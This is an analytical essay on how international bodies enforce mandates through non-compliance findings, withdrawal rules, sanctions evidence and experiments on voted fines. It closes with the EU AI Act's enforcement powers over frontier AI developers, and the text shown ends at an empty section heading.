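A government will be more willing to disclose a breach if disclosure leads to milder treatment. In December 2003, Libya admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme and agreed to give it up. The IAEA Board found it in non-compliance but reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council welcomed its cooperation. The United States soon lifted sanctions. Goldschmidt uses the case to show that a finding of non-compliance need not lead to punishment. Other factors may also have influenced Libya, which had negotiated with the United States and Britain for months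 and had seen the invasion of Iraq.

The Board was less consistent with South Korea and Egypt. South Korea reported in 2004 that its scientists had carried out undeclared enrichment and plutonium experiments. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, among other items, and some of its undeclared experiments took place as late as 2003. The Board made no formal finding against either state. It had some good reasons, since the amounts were small and both governments were cooperating. But South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's weapons, so a report would have been embarrassing. Iran later cited such inconsistencies in its defence.

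Goldschmidt proposes that any special report on a state should count as a report of non-compliance unless it says otherwise. One objection is that the Agency's staff might then bury serious problems in their general annual report. He thinks this unlikely, because a cover-up would ruin the Agency's credibility if discovered. His argument is persuasive for large secret programmes but less so for borderline cases, where, as the Carnegie Endowment (2011) points out, the Director General has wide discretion over what to bring to the Board.

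### Drafting the link

Grading the findings would help with those borderline cases. A mandate could set different responses for a reporting failure that the state has corrected, an unresolved breach, and deliberate obstruction or diversion. South Korea would then have received a formal finding without a penalty, and the Europeans could have responded to Iran's first breaches with something less than restoring every UN sanction.

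The state also needs a fixed time to correct the problem, and the mandate should specify what happens when that time runs out. Goldschmidt argued that when Syria was refusing access to suspected nuclear sites in 2008, the Board should have given it 30 days to provide access and then requested a special inspection. A short deadline can provoke a crisis, as it did in North Korea, but a finding puts little pressure on the state if the next vote comes 15 months later.

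Relief should depend on specific actions that inspectors can confirm, and should follow without another vote that a hostile member could block. The first stage of the Iran agreement worked this way. The terms should also bind members that apply their own sanctions, since a target will place little value on the end of UN measures if a large economy keeps the same restrictions under national law. Even so, relief still depends on governments keeping their promises, as the American exit from the agreement showed.

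Inspections should continue while the parties argue. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited disputes over access to undeclared sites to 24 days. Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency had 14 days to settle the matter, a commission of the agreement's participants had seven more to advise, and Iran then had three to comply. Decisions needed only five of the commission's eight votes, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access even if they voted together.

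Such a timetable does not help when a site is under attack. Iran's mission argues that the country's safeguards agreement does not specify how to apply it in wartime. A future treaty could fill that gap by letting a state postpone visits to unsafe sites while still requiring it to report where its material is and to open its undamaged sites. Grossi's proposal for gradual steps follows similar reasoning. A government at war may still refuse to reveal where its uranium is for fear that its enemies will bomb it, so the mandate would also need strict rules on who can see that information.

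## Preparing for withdrawal and retaliation

A government that objects to an inspection or a penalty may leave the treaty, as North Korea did, and the law usually allows this. In the deterrence model, a sanction can be no harsher than the consequences of leaving, because a member facing anything worse would leave. Anyone drafting a mandate therefore needs to know how easily members can leave and whether sanctions cause them to do so.

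### The law of leaving

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for withdrawal. Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty if the treaty's terms allow it or all the parties agree. Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Article 62 lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A state cannot use this argument if its own breach caused the change.

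In practice, members can leave more easily than these rules suggest. The politics website Good Authority reports no known case of an international organisation refusing to let a member go, even where the founding treaty had no exit clause. The World Health Organization came close when the Soviet Union and its allies announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving. It listed them as inactive members instead, but they still stopped taking part.

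Most treaties have an exit clause. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found exit clauses in 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, puts the share of agreements with an exit clause at 70 percent and finds that only 19 percent have an escape clause, which lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty.

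Treaties usually require six or twelve months' notice of withdrawal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calculates from Koremenos and Nau's data that a four-month notice period would be shorter than those in roughly seven out of ten agreements. Few withdrawal clauses make a state justify its decision, although some arms treaties require the state to name the "extraordinary events" that led to it.

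Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government that can leave if the treaty turns out badly is more willing to join, and may accept deeper commitments. Organisations that decide by majority vote are more likely to have such a clause than those that need unanimity, probably because states that can be outvoted want a way out. But Helfer warns that easy exit tempts governments to leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members that expect this will invest less in complying themselves.

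Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty still owes what it owed on the day it left, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Many investment treaties also protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after withdrawal, and some conventions on the laws of war delay a state's exit until the conflict it is fighting has ended.

### How often states leave, and why

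States withdraw from international organisations three or four times a year on average. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 488 exits from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, based on news archives and other records. Of these, 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions, in which the remaining members removed a state. About half of the states that withdrew later came back.

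By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave international bodies. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail, and stayed after winning lower costs. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tactic. A state is more likely to use it when its preferences have drifted from those of other members, or when its power is declining and it expects to have less influence later.

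States were no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than those without it. This is evidence against the fear that any power to punish will drive members out, but it does not show whether members that are penalised are more likely to leave than members that are not. Governments that fear strict enforcement may also never join a strict body, and those that do join may stay despite the penalties because strict bodies offer more benefits.

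The suspensions come closer to a direct test, because each of those states had suffered a penalty. Almost 80 percent of them returned to the organisation. But nearly 70 percent of the suspensions followed coups, rigged elections or similar setbacks to democracy, so many of these states may have returned because the government responsible had lost power.

Investment treaties provide the best evidence that costly rulings can lead states to withdraw. These treaties let a foreign company take a state to arbitration, and a state that loses can owe a large sum. Between 1995 and 2021, governments unilaterally ended 176 bilateral investment treaties. India ended 75 of them, most after it lost a case to an Australian company in 2011 and faced a series of new claims. One such treaty is worth little to a large economy, so the deterrence model predicts that a costly ruling will lead to exit. An EU member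 facing a fine of the same size would lose far more by leaving.

### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Canada appears to have withdrawn from the Kyoto Protocol to avoid a penalty. As Crossen notes, the protocol's members wanted a credible compliance system to back their binding targets, and they set up a committee with one branch to help states comply and another to enforce the targets. If a country emitted more than its allowance for 2008 to 2012, the enforcement branch would subtract the excess, plus 30 percent, from its allowance for the next period. It would also bar the country from selling emission rights and require it to submit a plan for returning to compliance.

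Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, which allowed it about 558 million tonnes a year. In 2010 it emitted about 690 million. At that rate, it would have exceeded its five-year allowance by about 660 million tonnes. The penalty would have cut its allowance for the next period by about 860 million tonnes, more than Canada emitted in a year.

Canada gave notice in December 2011. Its withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the five-year period ended and well before the enforcement branch could compare the final figures with the target. A departing state must still meet the obligations it incurred before leaving, but this rule did not help enforce the target, because Canada could not miss a five-year target until the five years were over.

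But Canada could have avoided the penalty without leaving. The deduction only mattered to a country that accepted a target for the second period, and Canada had already said it would not. Japan and Russia also refused a second target, and both stayed in the protocol. Being barred from selling emission rights would not have hurt Canada either, since it had none to spare. The penalties may not even have been legally binding, because the protocol required an amendment to make them so and the members never adopted one.

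The cost of meeting the target explains Canada's exit better than the penalty does, which I think was at most a minor reason. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would mean buying about C$14 billion worth of emission credits abroad. The government had also changed since a Liberal one ratified the protocol in 2002. The Conservatives, who took over in 2006, had opposed the protocol from the start. By leaving, they avoided both the duty to buy credits and a formal finding that Canada had failed to meet its commitment.

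The trading ban worked better on countries that had emission allowances to sell. Between 2008 and 2011 the enforcement branch suspended Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania from emissions trading because of faults in how they measured and reported their emissions. All five corrected the faults and regained their rights within a year, and none withdrew. Improving emissions reporting is much cheaper than cutting a country's emissions by a fifth, so these cases do not show that the ban would have made countries meet a demanding target.

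### Leaving the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. A president may fear an arrest warrant from the Court more than any fine on the state, although the warrant is not a sanction on the state in the sense used here. Under the Rome Statute, the Court's founding treaty, a member can leave one year after giving written notice to the UN Secretary-General. It must still meet obligations that arose while it was a member, and the Court can continue with matters it was already considering.

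| State | What the Court had done first | Notice or announcement | Earliest lawful exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | Prosecutor began examining political violence, April 2016 | October 2016 | October 2017 |
| Philippines | Prosecutor began examining killings in the "war on drugs", February 2018 | March 2018 | March 2019 |
| Hungary | Issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, November 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
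| Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger | Had investigated crimes in Mali since 2013, at Mali's own request | September 2025 | September 2026 |

Burundi and the Philippines left the International Criminal Court after its prosecutor began examining killings in which officials were implicated. Fear of prosecution is the obvious explanation, and President Rodrigo Duterte cited the examination when he announced the Philippines' withdrawal.

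Withdrawing the Philippines from the International Criminal Court did not protect Rodrigo Duterte. Philippine police arrested him in March 2025, six years after the exit, and sent him to The Hague over killings that took place while the country was still a member. That October the judges ruled that they had jurisdiction because the prosecutor's examination had begun before the exit took effect. The arrest also depended on domestic politics, since Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had refused to cooperate with the Court until his alliance with the Duterte family collapsed. Burundi has had no such political break. The Court's judges authorised an investigation there two days before the country's exit, but they could not make the government help.

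Viktor Orbán's government announced Hungary's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court in April 2025, while it was hosting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom it had a duty to arrest. Hungary was not under investigation, and the judges found it in breach of that duty in July, after it had given notice of withdrawal. The government was therefore objecting to the duty itself, since the only penalty it faced was a critical finding.

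Orbán lost the April 2026 election before the one-year notice period ended, which gave his successors a chance to revoke the notice. Gambia revoked its own notice in February 2017 after its president lost an election, and South Africa did so a month later, after a court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval to leave.

The three Sahel states, all under military rule, said they were leaving "with immediate effect", which the Rome Statute does not allow. A penalty seems unlikely to have been the cause. In Mali, the Court had prosecuted Islamist militants, not members of the government, and it had no investigation in Burkina Faso or Niger. The same governments had just left the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), and the two decisions look like parts of one foreign policy.

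Sanctions probably contributed to the break with ECOWAS. It had suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after coups, cut off trade and finance with Mali in 2022 and with Niger in 2023, and threatened to use force in Niger. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that the three states withdrew to save face. But Burkina Faso left too, although it had only been suspended. All three completed their withdrawal in January 2025, even though ECOWAS had lifted most of its sanctions on Niger almost a year earlier. Guinea, which ECOWAS had also suspended and sanctioned after a coup, remained a member.

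Several members have also stayed in the Court despite pressure from it. Kenya's parliament voted to leave when the Court charged the country's president and deputy president, but Kenya was still a member when both cases collapsed. Jordan and Mongolia did not give notice of withdrawal when the judges found that each had failed to arrest a visiting leader.

States also leave bodies that have no real power to punish them. Japan left the International Whaling Commission over its ban on commercial whaling, after trying for years to change the rule from inside. Together, these cases suggest that a penalty is most likely to make a state leave when it threatens the people who decide whether to leave, or when membership was already worth little to the state.

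### Retaliation against the Court

States that never joined a body can also retaliate against it. The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court, but the Court claims jurisdiction over Americans and citizens of allied countries for crimes on members' territory. In 2020 the American government imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a colleague over an investigation in Afghanistan. President Joe Biden lifted them in 2021. Donald Trump authorised new sanctions in February 2025, citing the Court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and by the end of that year they covered eight judges, the prosecutor and both deputy prosecutors.

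American sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court freeze their American assets, bar them from the country and forbid Americans to provide them with services. The officials can then lose credit cards and online accounts, and European banks may close their accounts out of caution. Russia, which like the United States is not a member of the Court, opened criminal cases against the prosecutor and several judges after the Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023.

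The judges had not dropped the Israeli warrants by the end of 2025, so the American measures had not achieved their main aim. Their effect on what prosecutors choose to investigate is harder to determine. In September 2021 a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, said he would stop giving priority to alleged crimes by American forces in Afghanistan, citing limited resources. The first sanctions had ended by then, but the threat of more may have influenced him.

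A body can prepare by keeping its money and data in more than one country, avoiding dependence on a single supplier, and promising to cover its officials' losses. Members can also forbid their companies to comply with another country's sanctions. The European Union has such a law for some American measures against Cuba and Iran, but many European firms left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. A government with close ties to the retaliating state may decide that membership is not worth this trouble.

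Members can retaliate too, by withholding dues or blocking appointments, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization. If a powerful member leaves, others may follow. Eight states left the UN Industrial Development Organization in the five years after Britain withdrew in 2012. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that withdrawals generally kill an organisation, but find that the departure of founding members can hasten its end. A body that expects to punish its largest contributor should therefore build up reserves first.

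### The price of making exit harder

A longer notice period is the mildest option. It keeps the obligations in force, gives the other members time to negotiate, and may last until an election. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) cites the theory that withdrawal clauses, especially those with long notice, can reduce the temptation to let others do the work. The period should be longer than the body needs to investigate a breach and reach a finding, or a state in breach can leave before the finding. But cautious governments will hesitate to join if a bad agreement would bind them for years, and a state that believes its security is at stake may ignore the notice period.

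The mandate can also make states liable after they leave for what they did as members. If the body in the deterrence model could still collect 50 from a state that had left, the state would lose 110 by leaving instead of 60, and a sanction of 110 would become credible. With a 5 percent chance of a wrong finding, that sanction is just enough to deter a breach worth 30, and an innocent member's expected loss stays below 3. With a 30 percent chance, the expected loss would be 16.5, more than the 10 that membership is worth to an innocent member, so it would refuse to join a body it would have joined if leaving were easier.

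Holding a state liable after it leaves is acceptable only if the body's findings of breach are reliable. The body also needs something to collect, such as a deposit it already holds. Targets that run over several years need interim limits, so that a state cannot leave just before it is formally in breach. The Kyoto Protocol could have set an annual limit or barred members from leaving partway through a commitment period. Either change would have made the protocol less attractive to a government unsure of meeting its target.

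A state that leaves an international body can lose benefits such as market access, technology or votes. The prospect of these losses discourages members from leaving, but it also deters governments from joining if they think they might later want to leave. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow more powerful gives up more by agreeing to large losses on exit, because it could otherwise use its later strength to renegotiate. Such a state will often ask for easier exit or a larger share of the benefits before it joins. If the other members refuse, the country whose future conduct worries them most may stay out.

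The loss of benefits should also be reversible, because many states that withdraw later return. A mandate could let a former member return once it has paid any outstanding penalty and opened its records for the years it was away. If the terms are too harsh, a new government that wants to rejoin may find it easier to stay out.

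## Judging whether a sanction caused compliance

A government that complies after a sanction might have complied anyway, and one that defies a sanction may be a rare case in which an earlier threat failed. Single cases seldom settle whether sanctions work, because people mostly write about disputes that became serious. Researchers have therefore tallied the outcomes of hundreds of sanctions and tested penalties in laboratory experiments. They tend to find that penalties work better when an institution backs them, but the success rates depend heavily on which cases a researcher includes and what counts as success.

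### Why imposed sanctions look like failures

Suppose an international body threatens 100 members with a sanction, and 80 comply at once. It punishes the other 20, and two of them eventually comply. In total, 82 of the 100 members complied, but a researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find two successes in 20, or 10 percent. If the threat became more frightening and 95 members complied at once, the body would punish only the five most stubborn, and the success rate of imposed sanctions might fall to zero.

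Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) recall in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* that most early studies of sanctions examined a single prominent case, and that these cases were prominent because they had dragged on without success. Court rulings are similarly unrepresentative, because governments tend to settle the easier disputes and leave the hard ones to judges. Alter observes in *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?* that a completely effective legal system would have no cases left to decide. The share of rulings that states obey is therefore a poor measure of a court's influence.

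Counting the effect of threats as well as sanctions can overstate how much compliance they caused. If 82 of 100 members complied after a threat or a sanction, but 70 would have complied after a polite reminder, the threat and the sanction together changed the behaviour of only 12.

States also choose which mandates to accept, so members may comply more than outsiders even if the penalties have no effect. Suppose nine of the ten states in a treaty with strict penalties follow its rules, while only three of ten outsiders do. The same nine and the same three may have behaved that way before the treaty existed. The argument of Downs and colleagues about undemanding treaties rests on this kind of selection. Simmons separates two effects that produce the same high compliance rate. Governments that do not intend to keep a treaty may stay out if joining is burdensome, and members may change their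 behavior if breaking it has serious consequences. She describes the statistical methods for dealing with selection as highly imperfect. Comparing members with outsiders can also understate a treaty's effect, because some outsiders may adopt its norms without joining.

### What the success rates count

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott first published in 1985. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and called 9 or more a success, so a case had to score at least 3 on both. The table compares their result with later ones.

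| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | A fairly good result, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | The same 115 | A significant concession that nothing else explains better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | The target gave way at least partly | 27% |
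| Morgan and colleagues, broad | The same 1,412 | The target gave way or negotiated a settlement | 41% |
| Biersteker and colleagues | 63 UN episodes, 1991–2013 | UN sanctions helped to change the target's behaviour | 10% |

An updated table that Hufbauer published on Cato Unbound, a debate website, lists 76 successes and 148 failures between 1914 and 2014, again a success rate of 34 percent. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that optimists and sceptics both cite the study. Optimists point out that earlier scholars had expected a lower rate, while sceptics question how the study reached its figure.

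In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) examined the 40 claimed successes and accepted five. He concluded that force had decided 18 of the others, the target had made no real concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were unclear. The claimed successes included, for example, India's sanctions against the state of Hyderabad in 1948, although the Indian army had conquered it in four days. White rule in Rhodesia ended in 1979, fourteen years after sanctions began. Pape attributes this to guerrillas, who gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid from the mid-1970s.

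Pape is right about Hyderabad, but his method probably undercounts successes. If a war and an embargo together force a government to negotiate, he credits the war, even if the government could have kept fighting without the embargo. Elliott defended the original study, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. His count also leaves out trade disputes, where he accepts that economic pressure can be useful, so it has little bearing on the World Trade Organization. He also reclassifies the League of Nations' pressure on Greece in 1925 as something other than an economic sanction, because the League's Council had rejected economic sanctions in favour of a naval demonstration, but Greece still gave way to the League.

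The study's advice on how to design sanctions also has weak support. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the cases with a different statistical method and found that most of the relationships behind that advice were not statistically significant.

Morgan and colleagues built their dataset partly to capture threats. Of their 1,412 cases, 567 were threats that nobody carried out. Of the 576 successes on their broad definition, 262 came at the threat stage, so a study of only imposed sanctions would miss nearly half of the successes. The totals do not give an exact success rate for threats, because some sanctions came without a threat. If unresolved cases count as failures, the rate is between 19 and 46 percent, well below the 80 percent in the invented example.

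The measured success rate depends as much on how researchers treat missing outcomes as on how they define success. Morgan and colleagues had no final outcome for 388 cases, which were either still running or impossible to trace. Leaving these out raises the success rate from 27 to 38 percent under the strict definition and from 41 to 56 percent under the broad one.

Few of these cases involve a penalty for a formal finding of breach. Almost half are trade disputes. In another 71, the United States threatened members of the International Criminal Court to get them to sign treaties exempting American citizens from prosecution. A "success" in those 71 cases meant that a state had given in to pressure, not that it had kept an obligation.

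The economist Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues launched the Global Sanctions Database in 2020. Its 2025 release covers more than 1,500 cases from 1950 to 2023. Its coders judge success mainly from official statements, which makes the coding consistent but relies on governments to be candid about their own policies. In the first version, the success rate rose until the mid-1990s and then fell.

The most relevant count for an international body comes from a 2016 study of targeted UN sanctions by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho. They divided each set of sanctions into episodes, because the Security Council often changes its demands, and asked whether the sanctions had served each of three purposes. The Council may want to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, constrain it by cutting off money or weapons, or signal that it has broken a norm. Sanctions were effective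 in 10 percent of the attempts to coerce, but in a little over a quarter of the attempts to constrain or to signal. An arms embargo that weakens a militia without changing its aims has therefore partly succeeded, although it has not produced compliance.

### Acting alone or through an institution

Several early studies found, surprisingly, that sanctions worked no better when more states joined in, and sometimes worked worse. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, tested three explanations: states might seek partners mainly in the hardest disputes, coalitions might find it harder to compromise with the target, or coalitions might tend to break up. The evidence favoured the third. Governments agree to take part, but exporters then press them to resume trade, so the target waits for the coalition to break up.

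Drezner found that cooperation helped when an international organisation supported it, but coalitions without that support did worse than a single state acting alone. He argues that organisations hold coalitions together by reassuring each government that the others are still taking part, helping it resist domestic pressure, and sometimes compensating it for its losses. They rarely do so by punishing members that drop out. Only 10 of his 110 observations involved significant cooperation, so his evidence on this point was thin.

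Sanctions by coalitions look more effective in the newer data. *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan 2009) used an earlier version of the threat data and found that sanctions by several states worked more often than those by one. The advantage depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an institution was involved. A coalition with several demands may split when the target offers to meet only some of them, and an institution can hold its members to a common position. In the updated data, excluding cases with no known outcome, targets gave way at least partly in 51 percent of cases with several sanctioning states and 31 percent of cases with one.

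In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) tested how much such results depend on the choice of statistical model. They ran models with every possible combination of 18 factors proposed in earlier studies, 262,143 models in all. Only the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target consistently predicted success for both threats and imposed sanctions. The number of sanctioning states had no consistent effect once the models controlled for other factors. This suggests that institutions contribute to success in some way other than by adding participants.

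Running more models does not remove the selection problem. Institutions may impose sanctions mostly when their members already agree or the target has few allies. Permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions against themselves, so the most powerful targets appear only in cases where states acted outside the Council. This difference in targets may explain some of the apparent benefit of acting through institutions.

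Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot reported in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025 that sanctions imposed without the UN were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year. They found no statistically clear effect on deaths for UN sanctions. The estimate is uncertain because governments often sanction countries that are already in crisis, although they tried to adjust for this. The study did not measure compliance, but its findings are a reason not to judge sanctions by their success rate alone.

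### Penalties that people choose for themselves

In an experiment, researchers can assign penalties at random instead of waiting for states to choose them. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) put people in groups of three and gave each player 20 points. Every point put into a common fund returned half a point to each of the three. A player who put in all 20 points therefore ended up 10 points worse off, while the other two gained 10 each.

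In one experiment, some groups faced a fine for anyone who contributed less than the full amount. A fine of 14 points was enough to deter a selfish player, but a fine of 4 was not. When the experimenters imposed the small fine, players contributed around 40 percent of their points, not much more than with no fine. When they imposed the large one, players contributed over 90 percent. But when groups adopted the small fine by vote, contributions rose to nearly two-thirds. Players who saw the fine win a majority expected others to contribute and were more willing to do so themselves. The large fine worked well even when nobody had voted for it, which suggests that consent matters most when the penalty is too weak to deter.

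Groups that vote for a fine may also contain more cooperative people. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) designed an experiment to separate this difference between groups from the effect of voting. Players were placed in groups of four and played in pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. Each group voted on whether to fine a player who defected against a cooperator 12 points. The fine would reduce the defector's earnings to 48, so a player paired with a cooperator would earn more by cooperating.

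A computer then decided at random whether to follow the vote or ignore it and choose a rule itself. This let the researchers compare players who had voted the same way and faced the same fine. Among players who had voted for the fine, about 80 percent cooperated when it was chosen by vote, compared with fewer than 60 percent when the computer chose it. Voting itself seems to have increased cooperation, though part of the effect may come from information, since a player who learns that the fine won the vote also learns that others want to cooperate.

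In an experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006), each player in a group of 12 chose, in each of 30 rounds, between a community that allowed punishment and one that did not. Each player had 20 tokens to contribute, and the contributions in each community grew by 60 percent before its members shared them equally. Where punishment was allowed, a player could also spend one token to take three from someone else. About a third of the players chose that community at first. By the end, more than 90 percent were choosing it and contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other community had fallen close to zero. This supports the view that strict enforcement can attract members once they see its benefits. However, these players could compare earnings every round and switch freely.

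A power to punish can also discourage compliance if people use it badly. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each player in a group of four had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Players could again spend one token to take three from another player. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to under 6 in Athens. In some cities, players often punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. This was more common in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and weaker rule of law. The result supports requiring an independent ruling that a member has breached its obligations before any other member may punish it.

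### From students to states

The experiments with voted fines left out much of what makes international enforcement difficult. The computer detected every breach, always collected the fine and never accused an innocent player, so in the earlier deterrence model p and q were both 1 and f was zero. Players also could not leave to escape the fine.

A state also differs from an individual student playing for small sums of money. A student who voted for a fine later had to obey it, whereas a treaty may bind a government that opposed it from the start, as Canada's Conservatives did with the Kyoto Protocol. The players also had roughly equal power to punish one another, but few small states can punish a large state as severely as it can punish them.

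Survey experiments are a little closer to politics. Simmons describes work by Michael Tomz in which people were much more likely to oppose a policy after learning that it violated international law. She cautions that such opinions do not translate easily into electoral pressure. Experiments can show that a procedure is able to change behaviour, but the size of the effect in a laboratory is no guide to its size among governments.

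### Checking a claimed success

When someone says that a sanction produced compliance, four questions help to test the claim.

1. What would the state have done without the sanction? Its behaviour before the first threat gives a baseline, and so does the behaviour of similar states that faced no sanction. Russia's output of ozone-damaging chemicals, for instance, had already fallen before other countries put pressure on it.
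2. What else changed at the time? Pape looks at timing. If a government concedes years after sanctions began but soon after a military threat, the threat is the better explanation, unless its leaders said otherwise at the time. If both came within days of each other and no such statements survive, he leaves the case undecided. The same test works for elections, loans and changes in prices.
3. How much did the state give up? In 1956 Egypt rejected international control of the Suez Canal but let foreign ships use their own pilots, under Egyptian authority. Pape rightly does not count this as a concession. A new law that nobody enforces deserves similar suspicion.
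4. Did the change last? Morgan and colleagues close a case once the target has satisfied the sanctioning state, so a later relapse may not affect the score. Germany's acceptance of the May 1921 payment schedule would count as a success on that basis, although the payments soon faltered.

Poland's government replaced its disciplinary chamber for judges only after nine months of daily penalties, so it probably would not have done so without outside pressure. But the change was only partial, and the daily penalties were only part of the reason for it, because the EU was withholding far larger sums at the same time.

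## What public bodies can do to frontier AI developers today

No international body has a mandate to punish a state for how it develops frontier AI. The UN Security Council could in theory call a dangerous AI project a threat to the peace, but the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto its decisions. Public bodies have more power over the companies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation of its 2025 frontier AI safety law. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and take its model off the European market. The international declarations and dialogues that governments agreed to in the autumn of 2026 carry no penalties.

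### The EU's mandate

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. A company that offers one in the EU must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to fine developers only since 2 August 2026.

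The Commission's AI Office investigates, and the Commission decides whether there was a breach and how to respond. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists the powers in order of severity.

| Power | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents and other records | As part of supervision |
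| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to source code if needed | The information is insufficient, or the EU's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Order the developer to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Non-compliance or a serious systemic risk |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach |

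For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum fine would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for developers that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 sets the same 3 percent ceiling for obstruction as for breaking the main duties. Setting equal ceilings is good drafting, for the same reason as in nuclear inspections.

The Act sets a higher maximum fine for practices it bans outright. A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's turnover. National authorities share enforcement of that ban with the AI Office, and some governments have been slow to prepare for their part of the Act. By March 2026 only eight of the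 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Central enforcement avoids that delay for general-purpose models.

A case can end without a fine. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it asks for access or orders corrective measures. If the developer offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. This gives the developer a reason to cooperate early, although vague commitments would let it avoid further action while changing little. If the Commission instead restricts a model, Article 93 sets no end date for the restriction.

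Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer and let the developer respond. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Germany had a hearing before the Reparation Commission but could not appeal to a court. Court review matters here because most of the supervised companies are foreign and may suspect Europe of favouring its own weaker industry.

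Article 101 says the Commission "may" fine a developer, so the penalty is discretionary. National ministers do not vote on it, so a developer cannot avoid a fine by winning their support. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, which may make it hesitate to impose one. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. That same month, the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and to four European campaigners. President Trump had already threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

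### What the Commission has used so far

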